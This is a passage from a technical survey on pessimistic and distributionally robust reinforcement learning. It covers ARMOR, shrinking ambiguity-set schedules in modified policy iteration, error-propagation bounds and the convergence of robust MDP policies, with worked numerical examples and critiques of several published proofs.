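The data may come from a different policy than the one the planner wants to improve, as when a robot's records show it doing another task. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to this case with a method called ARMOR. The planner can choose any reference policy, and ARMOR maximizes the worst-case gain over it across all transition and reward models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how much worse the fit may be.

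For any $\alpha$ large enough to keep the true model in the set, ARMOR guarantees that the new policy is no worse than the reference. As before, this is because copying the reference always gives a gain of zero. The guarantee requires that the planner can represent both the true model and the reference policy, and that it solves the optimization exactly. The neural-network version only approximates the solution, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

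This makes a poorly chosen level of caution less harmful. If $\alpha$ is too large, the planner may miss improvements, but it will not fall below the reference. An ordinary robust planner has no such limit on its losses. ARMOR still needs a well-chosen $\alpha$ to compete with the best policy the data cover, and the theoretical bound also requires the data to cover the reference.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row. The agent starts in the middle, and the data contain only moves to the left, where the last cell gives a reward of 0.1. The reference policy always moves right, where the last cell gives a reward of 1, but the agent has no data from that side. A typical offline method goes left. ARMOR goes right and gets the reward of 1, because one of the models consistent with the data has a high reward on the right, and going left would fall far short of the reference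 policy under that model.

If the reward on the right were actually 0, ARMOR would make the same choice for the same reason. It would earn 0, the same as the reference, and give up the 0.1 that is available on the left according to the data.

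## Policy iteration with pessimism that shrinks as visits accumulate

A margin of safety that suits ten trials is far too wide after 1,000. An agent that keeps collecting data therefore needs a pessimism schedule, which sets the radius from the visit count or elapsed time. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, built such a schedule into modified policy iteration, which applies only a few Bellman updates to each policy before improving it. They wanted an agent that avoids dangerous mistakes early in training and still ends up with the optimal policy.

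Their convergence theorem is weaker than this, mainly because it takes the worst case over the agent's actions rather than over the transition probabilities. But a similar proof works for a shrinking set around the estimated transition probabilities.

### A worst case over actions

In round $t$, the algorithm picks the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that looks best under the current values $v_t$. It then evaluates that policy with $m$ pessimistic updates:

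$$v_{t+1} = \bigl(T^{\pi_{t+1}}_{\epsilon_t}\bigr)^m v_t.$$

Smirnova and colleagues require the pessimistic update to be a lower bound on the exact one, and a reasonably tight one:

$$T^\pi_\epsilon v \;\le\; T^\pi v \;\le\; T^\pi_\epsilon v + \epsilon.$$

The gaps must also fade, in the sense that $\sum_i \gamma^i \|\epsilon_{N-i}\|_\infty$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows.

To build such an update, they draw a KL ball around the policy's action probabilities in each state:

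$$\mathcal{U}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{\tilde\pi : D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)) \le \epsilon(s) \text{ for every } s\}.$$

The update uses the policy in this ball that gives the lowest value. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then collecting $v$ in the next state. The worst-case policy is

$$\tilde\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \pi(a|s)\,e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda(s)}.$$

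This is the same exponential reweighting as in a KL ball around transition probabilities, but it now shifts probability towards the worst actions instead of the worst next states. The temperature $\lambda(s)$ depends on the radius. It minimizes

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,e^{-Q(s,a)/\lambda} + \lambda\,\epsilon(s),$$

which is a convex problem in one variable for each state. As the radius shrinks to zero, the temperature goes to infinity and the worst-case policy approaches the original one. The extra computation grows with the number of actions and not with the number of states, which makes the method practical for large problems.

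Suppose a planner in the two-action example chooses with equal probability between the safe action, worth 6, and the risky one, worth 7, for an expected value of 6.5. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case policy takes the safe action with probability 0.72, and the value falls to 6.28. At a radius of 0.01, that probability is 0.57 and the value is 6.43.

The schedule sets the radius from $n_t(s)$, the number of visits to the state:

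$$\epsilon_t(s) = C\,n_t(s)^{-\eta}.$$

$C$ sets the overall size of the radius, and $\eta$ sets how fast it shrinks. With $C=1$ and $\eta=0.5$, the radius is 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. Smirnova and colleagues remark that lower values of the two parameters make the method more robust and slower to converge. This is true of $\eta$, but a lower $C$ makes the set smaller and the method less robust.

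### Checking the convergence theorem

For rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $S$ states, Smirnova and colleagues state that after $N$ rounds the largest error in the computed values is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\gamma^N \max_s |v^*(s)-v_0(s)| + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,E_N\Bigr].$$

The first term is the fading effect of the starting guess. The second comes from the pessimism added in each round, with

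$$E_N = O\!\left(\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{S}{N}\Bigr)^{\eta}\right).$$

They add a safety guarantee, that the computed values never exceed $v^*$.

This result does not account for errors in the transition estimates. Smirnova and colleagues motivate the method by the errors that come from finite data, but the proof takes $T^\pi$ to be the exact update, and the only error is the one the algorithm adds on purpose. Suppose the risky action succeeded in nine of the planner's ten trials, giving it an estimated value of 9. The fair coin toss then has an estimated value of 7.5. At a radius of 0.1 its worst-case value is 6.84, still above its true value of 6.5. The worst case varies only the mix of actions, so it can never fall below the lowest estimated action value. If the estimates for all the actions are too high, the worst case may be too high at any radius.

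Another problem is that the improvement step normally produces a deterministic policy. Any policy that gives positive probability to another action is at infinite KL divergence from it, so a ball of any radius contains only the policy itself. Unless two actions tie, the algorithm is therefore ordinary modified policy iteration. After seven successes in ten trials, it takes the risky action and values it at 7, as the plug-in planner does. It still converges if the transition probabilities are right, but only because it is no longer pessimistic.

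The theorem also needs a cut-off, missing from the schedule above, that sets the radius to zero in states with fewer than $t/S$ visits. If the agent visits one state per round, $t/S$ is the average visit count. With ten states and $\eta = 0.5$, after 1,000 rounds a state with 100 visits has a radius of 0.1, while a state with 99 visits, or none, has no pessimism. The cut-off therefore removes pessimism from the states with the least data, although the method is meant to guard against thin data. The proof requires the cut-off to keep the largest radius below $C(S/t)^\eta$. The published pseudocode omits it, so rarely visited states keep a large radius, but the theorem's rate no longer follows.

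A similar problem arises when the schedule counts visits to states instead of state-action pairs. If an agent visited a state 1,000 times but took the risky action on only ten of those visits, the schedule reduces pessimism about that action based on all 1,000 visits, even though only ten provide evidence about it.

The stated rate is also too fast. To bound the loss from reweighting the actions, Smirnova and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, by which the L1 distance between two distributions is at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. A KL radius of $\epsilon$ can therefore lower the value by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the last step of the proof they write $\epsilon$ where $\sqrt\epsilon$ belongs, and $\epsilon$ is the smaller of the two once it falls below 1. With the square root restored, the argument supports

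$$E_N = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\frac{S}{N}\Bigr)^{\eta/2}\right).$$

In the coin toss, the radius falls by a factor of ten between 100 and 10,000 visits, but the penalty falls only from 0.22 to 0.07, a factor of about three. Smirnova and colleagues suggest $\eta = 1/2$ because the error of a sample average shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. The corrected rate is then $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. They would need $\eta = 1$ to get the rate they intended.

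The safety guarantee holds if the initial guess is no higher than $v^*$, but it compares the computed value with the optimal value, not with the current policy's return. If the optimal policy earns 7 and the current policy earns 5, a computed value of 6.5 satisfies the theorem but overstates the current policy's return by 1.5.

### The entropy-regularized version

Smirnova and colleagues extend the method to policies that always randomize. The planner receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy under this bonus has probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, and the worst-case reweighting turns them into

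$$\tilde\pi(a|s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac1\alpha - \frac{1}{\lambda(s)}\Bigr)Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

When $\lambda(s)$ equals $\alpha$, the worst-case policy picks all actions equally often, and when $\lambda(s)$ is below $\alpha$, it favours the bad ones. Every action now has positive probability, so the KL ball contains more than one policy.

This brings the pessimism back, but the planner now solves a different problem. To show convergence, Smirnova and colleagues rely on an error bound from *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019). It measures the distance to the best policy with the bonus included. The same paper shows that, with $A$ actions, that policy falls short of the true optimum by at most $\alpha \log A/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, this bound is about 3.5, and it does not shrink as data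 accumulate.

Reducing $\alpha$ over time closes the gap but also removes the pessimism. Writing out the KL divergence from a policy proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$ shows that the average $Q$ under any policy in the ball is at least

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \alpha\,(\epsilon + \log A).$$

The penalty therefore goes to zero as $\alpha$ does, however large the radius. In the two-action example with $\alpha = 1$, the planner takes the risky action 73% of the time, and a radius of 0.1 lowers the policy's value from 6.73 to 6.52. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same radius lowers the value by only 0.02.

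### The robot experiments

The practical version of the method modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that trains neural networks with an entropy bonus. Robots have continuous actions, so the exact reweighting is too hard to compute. Smirnova and colleagues approximate the reweighting's penalty by the variance of $Q$ across the policy's actions, divided by $2\lambda$. They estimate this variance from the slope of $Q$ at the policy's average action, and add a reward term that steers the agent towards states where it is low.

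The experiments compared DR-SAC, the paper's version of SAC, with plain SAC on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, chosen because results on them varied most during training. Each algorithm trained with five random seeds, and DR-SAC used $C=1$ and $\eta=0.5$. The table gives the percentage change from SAC to DR-SAC over 100 test runs of the final policies.

| Measure | Hopper | Walker2D |
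|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1.7 ± 89 | −0.4 ± 48 |
| Standard deviation of return | −76 ± 21 | −78 ± 48 |
| Average episode length | +8 ± 82 | +4.8 ± 89 |
| Standard deviation of episode length | −76 ± 13 | −77 ± 42 |

The returns became much more consistent, and in videos the robots moved more slowly and less abruptly. The average return did not change significantly, but the margins of error are so wide that a large loss or gain could have gone unnoticed.

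We can learn little about the schedule from these results. Smirnova and colleagues divided each dimension of the state into ten bins and counted visits to each combination of bins. A robot with a ten-dimensional state would have ten billion combinations. Most counts probably stayed very low, in which case the radius hardly shrank. They also didn't compare the schedule with a constant radius or test other values of $C$ and $\eta$.

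It is also unclear how the reward term makes the policy cautious. The term has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi(s)$ is the variance penalty in state $s$. When these terms are discounted and summed along a path, they cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state. If $\Phi$ stayed fixed, every policy's return from that state would change by the same amount, so their ranking would not change. $\Phi$ does change as the agent learns, so the term can still affect training. But the steadier returns may come more from this effect on learning than from planning for a worst case.

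### The error-propagation lemma

The part of the theory that still holds is a general lemma about errors in modified policy iteration, from *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues, 2012).

A lemma of this kind is necessary because the contraction argument fails for modified policy iteration when $m$ is greater than 1. Scherrer and colleagues give an example with two states. The reward per period is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other. Suppose the first state's value is very slightly higher in one initial guess, and the second's is very slightly higher in another. The agent then chooses the first state under one guess and the second state under the other. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $m = 5$, the next values differ by about 3.8 in both states, however close the two guesses were.

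Scherrer and colleagues therefore follow the errors from round to round. Let $e_t$ be the evaluation error in round $t$, so that $v_t = (T^{\pi_t})^m v_{t-1} + e_t$. Let $g_t$ be the greedy error, the most that one update with $\pi_t$ can fall short of one update with the best available policy. Their proof tracks the Bellman residual $v_t - T^{\pi_{t+1}}v_t$, which measures how much the next update would lower the values. An upper bound on the residual shrinks by a factor of $\gamma^m$ in each round, and the new errors add at most $(1+\gamma)\|e_t\|_\infty + \|g_{t+1}\|_\infty$. The residual in turn limits how far the computed values can exceed what the policy earns, and how fast the gap to the optimum closes. Putting these bounds together gives

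$$\|v^* - v^{\pi_N}\|_\infty \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl[\,2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\gamma^i\|e_{N-i}\|_\infty + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\|g_{N-i}\|_\infty + 2\gamma^N\|v^*-v_0\|_\infty\Bigr].$$

The powers of $\gamma$ give recent errors the most weight, as Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out in a longer version of the paper (2015). At $\gamma = 0.98$, an error made 228 rounds ago has a hundredth of the weight of a new one. An agent can therefore be very pessimistic at first without harming its final policy, as long as the pessimism fades.

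If the errors do not shrink to zero, the bound converges to $(2\gamma e + g)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $e$ and $g$ are the largest errors of each kind. At $\gamma = 0.98$, an evaluation error of 0.01 in every round contributes 49 to the bound, while the largest possible loss with rewards between 0 and 1 is 50. The lemma is useful for proving convergence, but at realistic error levels its bound is often no smaller than the largest possible loss.

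Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, derive how fast the computed values converge to $v^*$. If the errors shrink like a power of $1/N$, or even as slowly as $1/\log N$, the values converge at the same rate. If the errors shrink faster than $\gamma^N$, the values converge as fast as they would without errors. With an error proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, their theorem gives the corrected rate of $N^{-\eta/2}$ for the action-based method.

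### A shrinking set around the estimated transitions

To guard against estimation error, the planner can put the shrinking set around the transition probabilities. Each round then has four steps:

1. Add the new observations to the counts, recompute the nominal model, and set a radius $\psi_t(s,a)$ for each state and action.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest worst-case value under $v_t$.
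3. Apply that policy's robust update $m$ times, finding the worst distributions afresh each time.
4. Collect more data and start the next round.

This planner is pessimistic about deterministic policies too, because the worst case changes where an action leads and not which action the agent takes.

The lemma applies if we treat each robust update as an ordinary update with an error. Let $\psi_t$ be the largest L1 radius over all states and actions, and let $d_t$ be the largest L1 distance between the nominal model and the true one. Every distribution in a ball is then within $\psi_t + d_t$ of the truth. With rewards between 0 and 1, the outcomes of an action differ in value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. An L1 distance of $x$ moves at most $x/2$ of probability, so one robust update differs from the true one by at most

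$$\kappa_t = \frac{\psi_t + d_t}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

Over $m$ updates these differences add up to an evaluation error of at most $\kappa_t(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{m-1})$, which is less than $\kappa_t/(1-\gamma)$. The planner also chooses actions by their worst-case values. Each of these is within $\kappa_t$ of the true value, so the greedy error, the gap between the chosen action and the best one, is at most $2\kappa_t$. If the radius and the estimation error both go to zero for every state and action, $\kappa_t$ does too. By the lemma, the policy's loss then goes to zero, and the computed values converge to $v^*$.

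The convergence argument requires only that the radius shrink to zero and that the nominal model be accurate. The uncertainty set does not have to contain the true model, although containing it keeps the forecasts safe during learning. A planner that kept the radius at zero throughout would also converge, so the reason to use a schedule is the protection it gives while data are scarce.

Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) proved in *Robust Modified Policy Iteration* that, for a fixed ambiguity set, the algorithm converges to the robust optimum, even when the planner finds the worst distributions only to within a tolerance. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) reports that many other natural fast schemes can cycle among suboptimal policies on a fixed set. If the set shrinks, the error from evaluating policies with the wrong model in the set goes to zero, because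 the bound on $\kappa_t$ holds for every model in the set.

The bound is a very loose guide to sample sizes. For $m = 1$, the contraction argument improves on the lemma, bounding the long-run value error by $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. For this to guarantee an error of at most 1 at $\gamma = 0.98$, the radius and the estimation error must sum to at most 0.0008. With 100 states and two actions, an L1 radius of 0.0004 requires almost a billion visits to each state-action pair.

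The proof also relies on bounded rewards and a finite number of states. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a control problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and unbounded states. They prove that policy iteration converges to the optimum when its errors go to zero, but only if the errors stay below a threshold that depends on the starting controller. A larger early error could produce an unstable controller, whose cost is infinite. In such a problem, the harm from a very large initial radius might not fade.

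### How fast the radius should shrink

Suppose the planner uses a KL ball around the transition probabilities with radius $\rho = C\,n^{-\eta}$, where $n$ now counts visits to the state-action pair. By Pinsker's inequality, the pessimism adds an error of order $n^{-\eta/2}$, while the estimates have an error of order $n^{-1/2}$. The total error shrinks at the slower of these two rates.

With $\eta = 1$, the pessimism and the estimation error shrink at the same rate. The chi-squared radius has this form, with $n$ in the denominator. With a smaller $\eta$, the pessimism shrinks more slowly than the estimation error it is meant to cover. With a larger $\eta$, it shrinks faster than the error, so the planner loses its protection without converging any faster.

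In the two-action example, the planner switches to the risky action when $\rho$ falls below 0.0226. The table uses $C = 1$ and assumes the observed success rate stays at 0.7. The margins are approximate and are given in standard deviations of the estimated success rate.

| $\eta$ | Trials needed to choose the risky action | Margin at 100 trials | Margin at 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,961 | 4.5 | 14 |
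| 1 | 45 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.014 |

With the exponent of 0.5 from the robot experiments, a transition-based set would thus shrink far too slowly. After 1,961 trials, the planner still guards against an error of more than nine standard deviations. An exponent of 2 makes it almost a plug-in planner from the start.

A constant margin of 1.4 standard deviations gives about 84% coverage at any one time. Coverage at every update requires the extra logarithmic allowance, which doesn't prevent convergence because the radius still goes to zero.

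### Visit counts or elapsed time

A schedule can set each radius from the local visit count $N(s,a)$, or set one radius for the whole problem from the elapsed time $t$. Suppose a planner has observed $t = 10{,}000$ transitions across 100 state-action pairs, an average of 100 per pair. A local schedule sets $\rho = 1/N(s,a)$ for each pair, and an elapsed-time schedule sets $\rho = 100/t = 0.01$ for all of them.

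For a pair with five visits, the local schedule gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations and the elapsed-time schedule gives 0.3. For a pair with 2,000 visits, the local margin is still 1.4, but the elapsed-time margin is 6.3. Relative to the estimation error, the elapsed-time schedule is therefore less pessimistic where data are scarce than where they are plentiful. Its advantage is that the radius goes to zero in every state, wherever the agent goes. Under a local schedule, a pair that the agent stops visiting keeps its radius forever, which matters when the planner's own choices determine what it observes. The elapsed-time schedule does not solve that problem either, because the estimate for such a pair also stops improving, and the convergence proof needs both the radius and the estimation error to go to zero.

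Elapsed time can also mean rounds of computation, but 1,000 rounds on the same ten trials provide no more information about the risky action than one round does. If the planner shrank its radius as the rounds accumulated, it would gradually turn into the plug-in planner.

Schedules based on computing rounds make sense when the transition probabilities are known and caution serves some other purpose. *Finding the Near Optimal Policy via Adaptive Reduced Regularization in MDPs* (2020) describes such a schedule for policies with a regularization term, such as an entropy bonus. The planner reduces the term in stages and runs modified policy iteration within each stage. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

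Smirnova and Dohmatob tested several such schedules on a six-by-four grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. Each step costs 1, stepping into the cliff costs 100, and the discount factor is 0.9. They ran value iteration on the known model with an entropy bonus, whose weight they call the temperature. The bonus raises the computed values where a worst case would lower them, but the lemma depends only on the size of the error. In the windy versions, a gust sometimes pushes the agent one cell off course. The table gives the number of rounds needed for a stated accuracy of $10^{-8}$. Each column is a different schedule for the temperature in round $N$.

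| Chance of wind | Zero throughout | $(\gamma/2)^N$ | $\gamma^N$ | $1/N$ | $1/\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 29 | 166 | 15,691 | 247,394 |
| 15% | 24 | 27 | 55 | 136 | 6,379 |
| 30% | 31 | 32 | 54 | 93 | 3,440 |

A schedule that shrinks faster than $\gamma^N$ adds almost no rounds, as the theory predicts. Smirnova and Dohmatob illustrate a temperature schedule of $\gamma^N$, under which early policies keep away from the edge of the cliff and later ones follow the shortest path along it.

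The figures for slow schedules without wind probably understate the remaining error. In each case, the temperature was falling by the same amount per round when the planner stopped, about $4\times10^{-9}$. This suggests that the planner stopped when its values barely changed between rounds, which under a slow schedule can happen well before they reach the optimum. Under the $1/\sqrt N$ schedule, the temperature was still 0.002 when the planner stopped. An agent with a slowly shrinking radius has the same problem, because its values can stabilize while it is still pessimistic.

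*Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) bases caution, meaning how close each new policy stays to the last one, on measured error rather than on visit counts or elapsed time. In its example, which uses small mazes, a large random error disrupts the values every 100 iterations. A constant low level of caution leaves the policy oscillating, while a constant high level makes it reach the optimum very slowly. The proposed schedule raises the level when errors appear and lowers it when they stop. A planner with estimated transitions could do something similar by widening its ambiguity set whenever new observations fit the nominal model badly. It would still need visit counts for rarely tried actions, because they produce few observations that could reveal an error.

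## Whether robust policies converge to the optimal policy

A planner ends up with the optimal policy when its ambiguity set shrinks around an increasingly accurate nominal model, even if it solves each robust problem only approximately. If it solves each problem exactly, a shorter proof also gives a sufficient number of samples.

Suppose the planner receives $N$ independent observed transitions from every state and action, as it would from a simulator, and $N$ grows without limit. (An agent that has to gather its own data may stop seeing some actions.) Convergence can then mean four things:

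1. The robust value, which the planner can compute, approaches the true optimal value $v^*$.
2. The out-of-sample value of the robust policy approaches $v^*$.
3. From some sample size on, the robust policy is exactly optimal, which is known as lock-in.
4. The robust value is a safe return estimate along the way.

The two-action example shows how these differ. The table gives its outcome for large $N$, and $\delta$ is the failure rate of the L1 coverage formula.

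| L1 radius after $N$ trials | Robust value approaches | Planner ends up earning | Robust value is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 6 | always |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 7 | always |
| 0 (plug-in) | 7 | 7 | about half the time |
| $1/N$ | 7 | 7 | about half the time |
| Coverage radius with $\delta = 1/N^2$ | 7 | 7 | always |

At a fixed radius of 0.3, the risky action's robust value stays at about 5.5, so the planner keeps losing 1 on every decision. At a fixed radius of 0.1, the planner settles on the right action but still undervalues it by 0.5.

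### A proof for finite MDPs

Suppose the rewards depend only on the state and action and lie between 0 and $R$, and the true model lies in an L1 ambiguity set of radius $\psi$. Write $\hat v$ for the robust value and $\hat\pi$ for the robust policy. In every state,

$$\hat v \;\le\; v^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; v^*.$$

The left inequality holds because the set contains the true model, and the right one because no policy beats the optimal one. The policy's loss is therefore at most $v^* - \hat v$, so it is enough to bound how far the robust value falls below the optimum.

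Let $u$ be the worst-case value of the optimal policy. The robust policy has the best worst case, so $\hat v \ge u$. In a given state $s$, let $P$ be the true distribution over next states under the optimal action, and $p$ the distribution in the ball that is worst for $u$. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$v^*(s) - u(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s')\bigl[v^*(s') - u(s')\bigr] + \gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s') - p(s')\bigr]v^*(s').$$

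If $g$ is the largest difference between $v^*$ and $u$ in any state, the first sum is at most $g$. For the second sum, $P$ and $p$ are each within $\psi$ of the nominal distribution, so they are at most $2\psi$ apart, and turning one into the other moves at most $\psi$ of probability. Since $v^*$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, this changes the average by at most $\psi R/(1-\gamma)$. Hence $g \le \gamma g + \gamma\psi R/(1-\gamma)$, and

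$$v^* - v^{\hat\pi} \;\le\; v^* - \hat v \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\psi R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the rewards also depend on the next state, the $\gamma$ in the numerator disappears.

The robust policy eventually becomes and stays optimal because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. The suboptimal ones therefore have a smallest loss, which is positive. Once the bound on the robust policy's loss falls below that number, the policy must be optimal. If several policies are optimal, the planner may keep switching between them without any loss.

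As with modified policy iteration, convergence does not depend on coverage. Let $d$ be the largest L1 distance between the nominal and true distributions for any state and action. The same steps show that the robust value differs from $v^*$ by at most $\gamma(\psi+d)R/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, and that the policy's loss is at most twice that. By the law of large numbers, $d$ goes to zero with probability 1. So if the radius $\psi$ also goes to zero, the robust value and the policy's true value both converge to $v^*$, and the policy is optimal from some point on. This includes the plug-in planner, whose radius is always zero.

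The plug-in policy's loss is at most $\gamma dR/(1-\gamma)^2$. When the ambiguity set contains the true transition probabilities, $d$ is at most $\psi$, so the plug-in policy has the same guarantee as the robust one. With equal data on every action, this argument is not a reason to prefer either policy.

### How loose the bound is

If $\gamma = 0.9$, $R = 1$, and the best policy is worth 0.5 more than the second best, the bound of $90\psi$ guarantees that the robust policy is optimal once $\psi$ is below 0.0056. Using $\log 320$ from the two-action example, the L1 formula gives that radius after about 374,000 samples of each state-action pair. With 100 states and two actions, it requires about 5 million samples per pair, or about a billion transitions in all.

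In a repeated version of the two-action example, the bound requires far more trials than the planner needs. The planner chooses in every period between a certain reward of 0.65 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7. The gamble is worth 0.05 more per period, which adds up to the same gap of 0.5. Its outcome doesn't affect later periods, so the worst case lowers its value by only $\psi/2$ per period. If the observed success rate is 0.7, the planner takes the gamble once $\psi$ falls below 0.1, after 1,154 trials. The bound loses its $\gamma$ here because the reward depends on the outcome, and it would require 461,000 trials, about 400 times as many.

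The 400 is the square of 20, which is ten times two. The factor of ten comes from the spread in values. The proof allows one transition to decide between the best and worst possible futures, worth 10 and 0, while here it decides between 1 and 0. The factor of two arises because the proof allows the estimate to err in one direction and the worst case to lie the full radius further in the same direction, whereas in the repeated example the estimate happens to be exact.

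### How fast the radius may shrink

Consistency does not require a minimum radius, but a reliably safe estimate does. With a radius of $1/N$, the set in the two-action example contains the true success rate only if the observed frequency matches it exactly. That happens in 9% of records of 100 trials and 0.9% of records of 10,000. The estimate is safe in only 54% of records of 100 trials.

With a fixed $\delta$, the coverage radius goes to zero, as consistency requires, but the forecasts do not stay safe permanently. If the planner keeps updating the set, it will exclude the true transition probabilities infinitely often, unless the outcomes are certain. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about the fluctuations of averages.

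Letting $\delta$ fall as $1/N^2$ solves this. The radius becomes

$$\psi_N = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\bigl(SA\,2^S N^2\bigr)},$$

which still goes to zero, because $\log N$ grows much more slowly than $N$. The failure probabilities $1/N^2$ have a finite sum, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma this means that, with probability 1, only finitely many of the sets exclude the true model. From some point on, every forecast is safe. The chance of any failure after the first 100 trials is below 1%.

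The extra caution is modest. In the two-action example, the radius after 10,000 trials is 0.065, compared with 0.034 at $\delta = 0.05$. If the observed success rate is 0.7, the planner switches to the risky action after 809 trials, compared with 289 with a fixed $\delta$ and 1,016 with the version that limits the total failure rate to 5% from the first trial.

A fixed radius makes sense when it represents a change in the environment. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) study this case in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They show that the estimated robust value has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ and an approximately normal distribution, so an analyst can put a confidence interval around it. But the estimate converges to the robust optimum for that radius, and the policy that attains this optimum may differ from the true optimal policy. Their sample-size bound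 also has the square of the radius in its denominator. If the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, more data does not improve the accuracy that the bound guarantees, so the bound cannot be used to prove consistency.

### Demanding exponentially safe forecasts

A planner might want the probability that its forecast is too high to fall much faster than $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the length of the record. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) make this probability fall exponentially, roughly like $e^{-\rho N}$, for a $\rho$ that the user chooses. They prove that their estimator is the least conservative of all those whose overestimates become rare at least this fast.

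Their tool is large deviations theory, which measures how quickly the probability of a misleading record falls as the record grows. The ambiguity set contains every model under which the observed record has a rate of at most $\rho$. In the two-action example, a rate of 0.7 in the data when the true rate is $q$ has a probability that falls like $e^{-DN}$, with

$$D = 0.7\log\frac{0.7}{q} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{1-q}.$$

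This is the reversed KL divergence.

For $q = 0.6$, $D$ is 0.0216. Suppose a planner uses $\rho = 0.03$. If the risky action were really worth 6, a record with 70% successes would have probability about $e^{-0.0216N}$, far above the error probability the planner allows. After such a record, the planner must therefore value the action at no more than 6. It values it at 5.8, however long the record is, so it never takes the risky action. At $\rho = 0.01$, the planner takes the risky action but keeps valuing it at 6.3 instead of 7.

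The L1 formula behaves the same way. With $\delta = e^{-\rho N}$, the radius approaches $\sqrt{2\rho}$ instead of zero. Consistency for every possible model therefore requires failure probabilities that fall more slowly than exponentially. Li and colleagues cite Bennouna and Van Parys, who showed that for single decisions, penalties based on the variance are optimal in that slower regime, while sets based on relative entropy (KL divergence) are optimal in the exponential one.

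Unlike the $1/N^2$ schedule, the method needs only one continuous trajectory, in which each state depends on the last, and the planner does not have to know the policy that produced it. However, its uncertainty set is not rectangular, because all the states and actions share one error budget, and this makes finding the worst case NP-hard. Li and colleagues use a randomized search whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, though it worked well in their experiments.

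### Other distances

*Robust Markov Decision Processes with Data-Driven, Distance-Based Ambiguity Sets* (Ramani and Ghate, 2022) extends the finite theory beyond L1 balls, and Ramani's 2023 dissertation of the same title gives the proofs. For the robust values to converge and the robust policy to become and stay optimal, the radius must go to zero, and a small value of the chosen distance must imply a small L1 distance. The safe estimate requires a radius with known coverage.

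Ramani's dissertation shows that the theorem fails without the requirement on the distance. Suppose the distance between two distributions is zero whenever all their probabilities are rational, and an action pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. Observed frequencies are always rational, so even at a tiny radius the set contains the distribution in which the action always pays 0. The robust value is therefore 0 at every sample size, although the true value is 1 per period.

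For more sensible distances, the convergence rate depends on how fast the coverage radius shrinks and how the L1 distance grows with the radius. The table combines the two.

| Distance | L1 distance grows like | Coverage radius shrinks like | Value error shrinks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | the radius | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| Reversed KL divergence | its square root | $(\log N)/N$ | $\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$ |
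| Hellinger | its square root | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/4}$ |
| Wasserstein, finite states | the radius | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |

The Hellinger distance adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Its rate is poor because the dissertation derives its radius from the one for L1. That radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, although the actual Hellinger distance between the estimated and true probabilities shrinks like $1/N$ in a finite problem. A planner using the formula would need 16 times as much data to halve its error bound. Nobody knows how to compute the constants in the Wasserstein formula, and the dissertation's experiments use $1/\sqrt N$ as the radius.

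### Continuous states and actions

The proof for finite MDPs fails when outcomes are continuous. The empirical distribution of $N$ observed demands puts all its probability on at most $N$ values, and a continuous distribution gives those values probability zero. The L1 distance between the two distributions is therefore 2, the maximum, at every sample size.

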